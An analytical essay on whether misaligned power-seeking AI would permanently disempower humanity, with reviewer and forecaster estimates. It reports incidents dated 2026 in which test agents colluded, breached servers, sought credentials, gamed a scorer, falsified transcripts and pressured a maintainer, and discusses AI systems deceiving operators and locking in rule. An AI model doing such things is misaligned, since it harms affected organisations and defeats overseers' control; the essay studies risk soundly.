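Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They think people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's jobs. If they are right, AI systems will gain responsibility slowly, and people will have many chances to deal with failures before any system controls enough of the economy to threaten the rest.

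For catastrophic risks, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which broadly means making society better at withstanding failures and recovering from them. It argues that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would do much more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says of society's preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

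Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They respond to a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but who expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new areas and therefore supports restrictions on what companies can release. They describe ways to improve resilience without such restrictions. They also acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which is a problem for their position because these measures limit damage only if someone funds them.

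Their forecast conflicts with Carlsmith's less than it may seem to. They describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070, so his median outcome doesn't include it either. Someone could accept their whole forecast and still think permanent disempowerment has a one in twenty chance of happening. Their reasons for expecting slow change and continued human control count against a high probability, but they don't say how low it should be.

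*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, allows that the paper it criticises is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but denies that this is the important question. It also argues that some of that paper's predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Persuasion matters more for power-seeking, because a system that is good at it needs fewer machines of its own.

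### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against real targets. The largest case was OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended then.

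According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the number of production servers at 41. The agents also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

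The known harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* summarises the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Most of their attempts failed, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

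Hugging Face removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert, and later quarantined the weights of the main model involved. The agents held power over other people's machines for a few days and then lost it, so this is a very small example of temporary power.

Their aim was also limited. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how an automated scorer would judge their work. Even so, they carried on for days after finding a way to produce the correct answers, which they had done within hours of starting to communicate, because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. An agent with a small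 goal may keep seeking access if the goal is impossible or if it can't tell when it has succeeded.

OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for information, credentials and access that might help the group. This is closer to what Carlsmith means by power-seeking than ordinary cheating on a test is.

### The cases at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

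OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

The most serious harm was at the first organisation, where a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second case, a model published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour, until the registry's security systems removed it, and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the third case, a model broke into one company's application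 but stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real.

These cases are weaker evidence of misaligned power-seeking than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false, and it found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. The cases are more worrying as evidence about detection, because neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

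The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

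In the worst case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer, who refused. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and within about an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It found no resulting real-world harm. Because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, the 21% figure can't be used to estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

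None of the organisations gives a total cost. If each of these five episodes (Hugging Face, Anthropic's three and AISI's) had cost $10 million, an invented figure that may well be too high, it would take 100,000 such episodes to reach the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also finds no significant damage but warns against counting on this in future.

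### What contained failures leave open

Five contained episodes would be weak evidence about future ones even if future systems were no more capable. If each episode had a 45% chance of becoming uncontainable, there would still be about a 5% chance of containing all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A 45% chance is implausibly high for these particular systems, which were far too limited to overpower the world. But that judgement is based on what they could do, so it won't apply to systems that can do much more.

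The failures people see may also come mostly from the least dangerous systems. Suppose 90 weak misaligned systems act at the first opportunity and fail, while 10 strong ones wait until they can win. Until the strong ones act, people will have seen only 90 failed attempts, which are no evidence that the other 10 would fail.

This objection is much stronger for systems with long-term objectives, because a system gains from waiting only if its objectives extend past the wait. Carlsmith therefore applies the worry to systems whose objectives are sufficiently long-term. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks that ended with their runs, so they had little reason to wait. Agents trained to manage projects over several years might have more reason to.

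The model in Anthropic's third case stopped by itself, which may be because it cared about staying within its instructions or because it expected to get caught. Either motive would have led it to stop when it realised the target was real. Anthropic says the three cases are consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it warns against drawing conclusions from so few uncontrolled examples.

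Better concealment could also make the record less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Some of the defences also worked by a narrow margin. A tired maintainer, for example, might have accepted the code. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable one.

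### How the risk adds up over many episodes

Even if people contain each episode with high probability, they may not contain all of them. Suppose each has a 5% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment. If the episodes are independent and the risk stays the same, the chance that at least one of 20 ends that way is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If society instead learns enough from each episode to halve the risk of the next, the risks are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. The chance that at least one episode ends in disempowerment then stays below about 9.7%, however many episodes there are.

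| Risk in each new episode, starting from 5% | Total risk after 5 episodes | Total risk after 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous risk | 9% | 10% |
| 10% lower than the previous risk | 19% | 36% |
| Unchanged | 23% | 64% |
| 10% higher than the previous risk | 27% | 96% |

The rows are very far apart after 20 episodes but still fairly close together after five, when an observer would struggle to tell from the outcomes alone which row described the world.

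The 64% may be too high, because the episodes may not be independent. Perhaps the 5% reflects doubt about whether society's defences are good enough. If there is a 95% chance that they would hold in every episode and a 5% chance that they would fail in the first serious one, the total risk is 5% however many episodes there are. Each success then makes it more likely that the defences are good. This applies only while the systems stay similar, because a defence that has held 19 times against weak systems could fail against a stronger one.

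Learning therefore has to keep up with AI's growing capability. If better safeguards halve the risk from today's systems, but the next generation's greater capability doubles it again, each episode still carries a 5% risk and the total risk over 20 episodes remains 64%.

The events of July 2026 include both slow and fast learning. OpenAI staff had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. They closed the routes they had found and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had new ways to communicate and get online. In a passage that Axios quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

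Anthropic reacted much faster to a failure at another company. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations. However, AISI's agents started their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so a lesson about sealing off test environments didn't directly apply. But AISI admits that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of that access quickly enough as models improved. The Institute for Security and Technology had found a similar weakness in exercises in 2025, where monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do.

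Fewer incidents wouldn't be enough to show that society was learning, since stronger systems might just be hiding their behavior better. It would be more convincing if new models, tested in settings they couldn't distinguish from real use, passed up the same opportunities to seek power that earlier models had taken.

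## What would make disempowerment permanent

Even an uncontained takeover could end later. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, a huge army and a feared secret police, and it lasted about 70 years. Because Carlsmith's fifth premise requires a permanent loss of power, anyone who defends it needs a reason to think that AI rulers would last when human ones didn't, or that people would stay powerless even if those rulers fell.

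### Why human regimes fall

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman offer a reason of the first kind in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They ask which of the things that destabilised past governments would still matter. The table follows their list and adds economic decay.

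| What ended or changed regimes | Example | Would it threaten AI rulers? |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | New Soviet and Chinese leaders had different ideas from the old | Not through ageing, though a more capable new model is also a successor |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Much less, if loyal machines do the soldiers' work |
| Rivals | Spain conquered the Aztec empire | Only if more than one power remains |
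| Economic decay | Stagnation weakened the Soviet Union | Yes, if they can't keep power stations and chip factories running |
| Changing beliefs | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Only if the systems' goals can change |

The evidence on succession is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks it was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so the fact that AI systems don't age is a fairly small part of the case for permanence.

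Rival societies can weaken a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. If AI systems controlled the whole world, there would be no outside society to compare it with.

### How AI rule could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

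The first step is to preserve the goal. Writing has preserved ideas for thousands of years, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole digital mind and restart it to answer hard questions. It could also protect the stored data almost perfectly by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at each check, the majority is wrong about 1 time in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. The institution would have to spread the copies around the world, because a meteor that hit one building would damage every copy in it.

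Next, the institution has to keep acting on the goal. Governments today rely on people, who have their own aims and change their minds. AGI could do all the work instead, but a system that keeps learning might also change its goals, especially if they are not separate from the rest of its knowledge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. Copies with less exposure to new ideas could supervise those with more. For important decisions, the institution could restart several copies of the original mind, present the evidence to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing their minds, the institution could forbid anyone to think about it. If the institution were worried enough about change, it could stop all work on philosophy and technology.

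Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues think it would need enough surveillance to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming an equal power, or leaving to settle somewhere in space. They expect that much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, but in the extreme case the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person all day. In 2022, renting hardware that might match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion a year after twenty years, and AGI might have made the economy far larger by then.

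Natural disasters would be unlikely to end AI control soon. Ord puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A regime that faced the same risk every century would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. AI systems should have a better chance than that, because they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun.

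### The conditions for lock-in

This argument has three main conditions. The institution must be able to build AI systems that reliably share its goals, it must have uncontested military and economic dominance, and it must want to keep that dominance. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and enforcement solid. They are less sure that the goals would stay stable. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

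They describe several ways in which lock-in could fail even so:

- The institution could meet a more powerful alien civilisation.
- It will eventually run out of usable resources.
- Hackers might find a weakness that brings down a highly centralised world but would do limited harm in a divided one. This is their main uncertainty about enforcement.
- Moral reflection might lead every sufficiently thoughtful system to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different goals.

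Lock-in is part of Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls it one of the argument's weakest points and describes his own main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail.

Applying their work to the fifth premise raises a larger problem. They assume that somebody has learned to give AI systems the intended goals, and they explicitly set aside whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned AI had taken over. A misaligned system would have come to power because its makers failed to give it the goals they intended, and it would face the same problem whenever it tried to build a system more capable than itself.

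A single dominant AI system could avoid this problem by copying itself instead of training successors. With no rivals, it could spend centuries working on the problem or never build a better system. Competing AI systems would have much less time, because any that stopped improving would fall behind the others. Lock-in is plausible if one system wins, but much less plausible if many systems gain power together, a case Carlsmith's premise also covers.

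### Three claims about permanence

"Permanent disempowerment" can mean that humans never recover power, that the same AI systems stay in charge, or that the value of the future stays low. The fifth premise requires only that humans never recover power, which might be true even if the AI systems that took power can't keep it.

AI systems could keep overthrowing one another without power ever returning to people. Spain destroyed the Aztec state in 1521 and lost Mexico 300 years later, but the end of Spanish rule didn't restore the Aztec empire. The history of fallen dictatorships is good evidence that particular rulers don't last, but it is weaker evidence that humans would regain power from AI, because the dictators were replaced by other humans with much the same abilities.

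Conflict between AI systems could still give people a chance to regain some power. A weaker side might offer them weapons or legal rights in return for help. But such an alliance might not protect people after the conflict ends. The native groups that helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs came under Spanish rule afterwards.

Some definitions of lock-in fit only the second claim. Riedel, in a definition discussed in *What is lock in*, says values are locked in when a single AGI makes the decisions at the highest level and its values never change. Ord's definition is closer to the first claim, describing lock-in as a state where key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on whose options count, which is often hard to settle. It is easy to settle for the fifth premise, which is about what humans can change.

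| Scenario | Humans never recover power | Same AI systems stay in charge | Future's value stays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system with fixed, worthless goals rules for ever | True | True | True |
| AI systems keep replacing one another | True | False | Depends on the later systems |
| AI systems kill everyone, then break down | True | False | Very probably true |
| People win after 200 years of AI rule | False | False | Depends on what is left |

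In the scenario in the last row, people might get Earth back after the AI systems had sent probes to claim the rest of reachable space. Humans would have recovered power but lost much of what they could have done with it.

### Would people eventually win?

Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, doubts the fifth premise on the question of permanence. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* summarises the reviewers' main objections and lists Thorstad as sceptical of permanent disempowerment, to which he gave a probability of 0.5%. The summary does not give his reasoning.

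In a 2026 paper, Thorstad raises doubts about whether AI systems would seek so much power, and these doubts can be extended to whether they would want to keep it. Permanent rule requires a system to keep wanting power long after taking it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that their institution wants to stay dominant, but an AI system that seized power to finish a fifty-year project might have no reason to keep people out of government once the project was finished.

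The sceptic's case also seems stronger over long periods. If people have a 0.1% chance of regaining power each year, there is only about a 0.005% chance that they will still be powerless after 10,000 years. Given enough time, any constant chance of recovery, however small, makes the fifth premise false.

But people's chance of regaining control probably wouldn't stay constant. Their best opportunities would come early, while AI systems still needed human workers and some engineers could still run a power station without AI. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could start out stable enough to last only a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. They add that the argument from time also works in reverse, since a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one.

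Disempowerment becomes permanent if rulers make recovery impossible before people regain power. Suppose that each year people have a 0.5% chance of regaining power and their rulers have a 2% chance of making recovery impossible. People would then have about a one in five chance of ever regaining power, and nearly all recoveries would come in the first two centuries.

Thorstad's doubt is reasonable for AI systems that have limited goals or still depend on people. It is much less convincing for systems that can run an economy and defend themselves without human help, because if they failed, other AI systems would tend to take over. Doubts about permanence don't justify a figure as low as 0.5% unless the sceptic is also confident that systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would rarely go on to disempower humanity, even temporarily.

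### Extinction and survival

If AI systems killed everyone, the loss of power would be permanent at once, even if the systems stopped working soon afterwards. Dung gives extinction as his example of permanent disempowerment, and its permanence is the easiest to defend because it doesn't depend on the systems having stable goals or being able to watch billions of people. The whole difficulty is in killing every human, which RAND found would be very hard.

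As long as people survive, their disempowerment may not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to have children from extinction, and people who had lost that ability would still have some decades to find a remedy or outlast the machines. Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that people who have handed over a lot of authority may still have real decision rights, other systems they could switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Survivors without these could still rebuild them if they were free to organise and train their own engineers. If their rulers prevented that for several generations, recovery would become much less likely.

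The chance that a takeover would be permanent depends heavily on the chance that it would kill everyone. Suppose survivors have a 40% chance of eventually regaining power. If 30% of takeovers cause extinction, 72% are permanent. If 80% cause extinction, 92% are permanent, and the stability of AI rule hardly affects the result because only 20% of takeovers leave survivors.

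## How reviewers and forecasters judged these steps

A single probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise, disempowerment, has to account for how well people correct misaligned systems, how fast those systems improve, and whether a loss of power would last. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen reviewers, and later a group of forecasters, for their own estimates. Their probabilities for this premise range from 0% to 95%.

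### The twelve reviewers

Carlsmith published most of the reviews in December 2021, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and added two more later. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. The table lists the probability each reviewer gave to the last two premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Reviewer | Added | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
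|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 2021 | 95% | 98% |
| Anonymous software engineer on an AI research team | 2021 | 90% | 70% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 2022 | 80% | 95% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 2021 | 75% | No answer |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 2021 | 64% | 98% |
| Ben Levinstein | 2023 | 50% | 90% |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 2021 | 50% | 80% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 2021 | 30% | 75% |
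| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2021 | 20% | 50% |
| David Thorstad | 2021 | 0.5% | 98% |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | 2021 | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% |
| Nate Soares | 2021 | No separate figure | No separate figure |

The median of the eleven answers on disempowerment is 50%, and seven of the eleven are above Carlsmith's 40%. The median of the ten answers on catastrophe is 85%, somewhat below his 95%. The computer scientist may have misread the premise, because their answer on catastrophe is so far from the others.

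Soares merged several premises and gave a 95% chance of existential catastrophe from deployed misaligned systems, given only that APS systems are feasible and alignment is hard. If all those catastrophes would satisfy Carlsmith's last three premises, Soares's probability for the disempowerment step must be at least 95%. This fits his view that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to do far worse. Adding him to the other eleven would raise the median to 57%.

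The twelve invited reviewers are not a representative sample of experts, and several already worked on risks from AI. Still, many of them thought the overall risk was low. The software engineer thought high-impact power-seeking would lead to disempowerment with 90% probability, but gave such power-seeking only a 10% chance and reached a total of 2%. Wallace also estimated 2%, mainly because he thought APS systems were only 10% likely by 2070.

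### Why Aschenbrenner said 20%

Aschenbrenner bases his low figure on how societies already deal with powerful actors that don't share everyone's goals. In an August 2021 questionnaire for Open Philanthropy, he gives the examples of Amazon and China, which has 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Competitors and institutions keep both in check, and he expects misaligned AI to be kept in check the same way.

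Carlsmith replies that rivalry between AI systems protects only those who can still compete. He imagines a world of very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so none takes over, but humans can't compete with any of them and the future becomes centred on clicks.

The next question is whether people would stay competitive with misaligned APS systems. They might do so by building aligned APS systems that are just as capable, but this could be too hard. Otherwise they would need other advantages, such as better cybersecurity or the armies they already have. Carlsmith thinks these advantages would mostly give people more time while AI kept improving. He suspects that his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how much these advantages would achieve.

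Aschenbrenner emphasises hardware because governments can control it by ordinary physical means. If a system started wreaking havoc, the US Navy could stop chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres. Carlsmith objects that a system, once trained, might be dangerous even with a small share of the world's hardware. Governments might also be unsure that anything was wrong, or find an attack too politically damaging. Aschenbrenner's plan is much less convincing once a system has spread from a few known data centres to unknown machines.

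He also doubts that AI systems could take power by deceiving people for years. He says the American and Chinese armies would both have to put misaligned AI in charge, and the two systems would have to work together even though each country would have strong reasons to make its own system fight the other's. Carlsmith doesn't think the systems would need to work together. If nobody has learned how to align APS systems, he argues, both armies' systems will be misaligned, and each may deceive its operators for its own ends.

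Aschenbrenner thinks society is, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. Regulators suspended Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects. He also says that in 2020 no country tried human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, although these might have made vaccines available at least six months earlier. Carlsmith accepts that this caution could help, but notes that scientists have also done gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

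Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner may differ most over small gains in power. Carlsmith thinks Aschenbrenner assumes that people will correct every power grab short of a world takeover. Carlsmith can imagine a system that copies itself onto the internet, quietly makes money, and becomes one of many problems the world is dealing with. If people leave enough such gains uncorrected, AI systems could disempower humanity without attempting a coup.

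Aschenbrenner's 20% isn't quite comparable with Carlsmith's 40%, because Aschenbrenner mostly counted only disempowerment that would be catastrophic. He expects systems that people fail to stop to be only subtly misaligned, which also helps explain his 50% for the catastrophe step. Multiplying 20% by 50% gives 10%, but this may discount for subtle misalignment twice.

### The lowest, middle and highest answers

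Thorstad's 0.5% reflects his doubt about permanence. In 2021 he also wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to seek power. In June 2026 he argued that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the claim strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking, so he still rejects that argument after five years of rapid AI progress. But his 2026 objection is mostly about whether AI systems would seek so much power. It gives less support to his 0.5%, because that estimate assumes that misaligned systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

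The computer scientist, the other reviewer below 1%, complained that Carlsmith neglected the connection between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI. If people cause the early disasters by misusing AI, they could prompt better controls before misaligned systems become powerful enough to take over.

Levinstein and Tarsney both put the probability at 50%. Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people would hand power to AI voluntarily, and to advantages people might have besides intelligence. The first would raise the probability and the second would lower it. Tarsney was more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact power-seeking, and gave a 40% probability that it would occur.

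Kokotajlo thought disempowerment very likely after high-impact power-seeking because he was pessimistic about how civilisation would respond. He argued that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways to get no suitable ones. Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate step in the argument. This would have made the answers easier to interpret, because a society that has ignored ten clear warnings has different prospects from one surprised by its first disaster, and a single probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise has to cover both.

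### What the superforecasters said

Open Philanthropy also agreed to pay the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for reviews by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one answered independently in September 2022. The results list ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another, and more of them joined. The final figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts in May 2023.

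| Group | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts working alone, 2022 | 13.5% | 20% |
| Non-experts working alone, 2022 | 15% | 96.5% |
| Both groups working alone, 2022 | 13.5% | 76.5% |
| After discussion, with others added, 2023 | 5% | 40% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 40% | 95% |

The 2022 medians leave out one non-expert, who answered both questions with rough bounds such as "less than .5%".

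AI expertise made almost no difference to the answers on disempowerment, which ranged from 0% to 70%. On catastrophe, the forecasters were split. Of the twenty who gave a single number, seven said 20% or less and nine said 95% or more. The median was 76.5%, but only two people gave answers close to it. Most of the low answers came from the AI experts, but with ten people in each group, this may partly be chance.

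Both medians fell by about half or more after the discussion. The arguments may have persuaded people, but the newcomers may also have been more sceptical from the start, and the medians alone don't show how much each contributed.

Two forecasters reached low overall estimates by doubting different steps. One, a non-expert, gave misaligned systems a 40% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage if the earlier premises were true, but only a 4% chance of then disempowering humanity, for an overall estimate of 0.2%. The other, an AI expert, thought damage on that scale was only 2% likely but gave a 50% chance of disempowerment if such damage occurred, for an overall estimate of 0.04%.

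Some forecasters may have misunderstood the questions. One AI expert gave the catastrophe step a 10% probability, assuming the first five premises were true, but gave a total of 15%. The probability that all six are true can't be higher than the probability of the sixth given the other five. Perhaps the expert included catastrophes outside the argument in the total, or forgot that each answer should assume the earlier premises. Either mistake would make the separate figures a poor guide to what the expert believed.

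### Comparing only the last two steps

The totals combine disagreement about the last two steps with disagreement about the earlier ones. To isolate the last two, we can keep Carlsmith's 13.5% for the first four premises and replace only his figures for disempowerment and catastrophe.

| Source of the last two figures | Both steps together | Total with Carlsmith's first four | Their own total |
|---|---|---|---|
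| Kokotajlo, 2021 | 93% | 12.6% | 65% |
| Lifland, 2022 | 76% | 10.3% | 30% |
| Software engineer, 2021 | 63% | 8.5% | 2% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 38% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Garfinkel, 2021 | 22.5% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner, 2021 | 10% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 2% | 0.27% | 1% |
| Thorstad, 2021 | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's total is about three million times Thorstad's, but the ratio would fall to about 190 if both accepted Carlsmith's first four premises. Thorstad's 0.1% for the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, lowers his total more than his doubts about disempowerment do.

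By contrast, the superforecasters' 2023 medians for the first four premises multiply to 10.4%, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%, because their higher estimates for the first three premises largely offset their lower estimate for the fourth. Their medians for the last two premises multiply to 2%, compared with 38% for Carlsmith. So nearly all of their disagreement with him is about what happens after misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage.

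Rohin Shah also assigned probabilities to the six premises, before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter he reports an overall probability of 3%, which he would raise to about 4% because he had underestimated the fourth premise. His estimate was lower than Carlsmith's mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies, but he called the difference tiny compared with how uncertain they both were.

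### Do many steps make the answer too low?

Several reviewers worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone divides a claim into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability, the product will be small even if the claim is likely.

One cause is reluctance to give very high probabilities. If six steps are each 95% likely given the ones before, the chance that all six happen is 74%. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each step will get 26%.

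Forecasters may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose society is equally likely to be good or bad at correcting AI systems. If it is bad, high-impact power-seeking is 90% likely and leads to disempowerment 80% of the time. If it is good, those figures are 20% and 10%. A forecaster who averages 80% and 10% will give the disempowerment step 45%. But high-impact power-seeking is evidence that society is bad at correction. Once it has happened, the chance that society is bad rises from 50% to about 82%, and the correct answer is about 67%.

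Kokotajlo thought this problem affected his own numbers. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that his real view is somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six answers. The product is about 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%.

The same reluctance can also make the overall probability too high. If a forecaster believes one step has a 0.1% chance but writes 5% to avoid sounding dogmatic, the product will be fifty times too large.

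The superforecasters' median overall estimate was higher than the product of their median premise estimates in 2023, but lower in 2022. In May 2023, their medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.2%, while the median of their direct estimates was 1%. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. But when they worked alone in 2022, their medians multiplied to about 0.9%, while the median of their totals was 0.3%.

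Multiplying the median estimates for each step can give a different answer from the median total, even when every forecaster reasons perfectly. Suppose three forecasters consider two steps. One gives 10% and 80%, another gives 80% and 10%, and the third gives 10% for both. Their totals are 8%, 8% and 1%, so the median total is 8%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those gives 1%. So the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the actual forecasters' medians is not a better estimate of what the group believed than their median total of 1%, and the gap between the two is weak evidence of a mistake.

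Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but doesn't think the answer is to stop dividing claims into parts. In a reply to a reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he points out that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. Besides the three-premise version, which gave much the same total, his appendix includes a version in which readers estimate the probability that each claim is false.

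### Lifland's win conditions

Lifland published a related objection in September 2022. Carlsmith's premises focus on how a catastrophe could come about, and Lifland thinks this framing makes people underestimate the risk. He compares the future of AI to a strategy board game, where good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be confident of winning. The equivalent for AI is a stable state in which there is almost no chance that anybody builds misaligned systems able to disempower humanity. A possible intermediate goal would be for the major developers to slow down, use simpler AI to police dangerous systems, and do a great deal of alignment research.

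A reader estimating the disempowerment step is likely to picture a particular system, or group of systems, and ask whether people could stop it. A reader who thinks about win conditions has to ask what would prevent every other developer, then and later, from building another such system. If nothing would, a probability of 90% or more may be justified, but people are reluctant to go that high because it feels overconfident. Lifland gave disempowerment a probability of 80%. His overall estimate was 30%, or 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

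Carlsmith agrees that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and says the report could perhaps have emphasised this more. But he thinks a broader idea of "win states" would bring in too many other issues, because people could avoid disempowerment by AI and still misuse aligned systems, suffer a catastrophe unrelated to AI, or end up with a mediocre future. Lifland replies that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them.

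In principle, both framings should give the same answer, since the chance of avoiding disempowerment is 100% minus the chance of suffering it. Lifland's objection is about psychology, and a list of win conditions could create the opposite bias. For example, if safety requires five things and a cautious forecaster gives each 80%, the chance of all five is 33%. Researchers could measure the effect by giving each framing to half of a group of forecasters.

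### Why Carlsmith didn't defer to the superforecasters

Carlsmith said in October 2023 that the superforecasters' results had moved him somewhat, but not heavily, towards their view. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers without persuasive arguments, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people who had considered the risk thought it was lower than he did.

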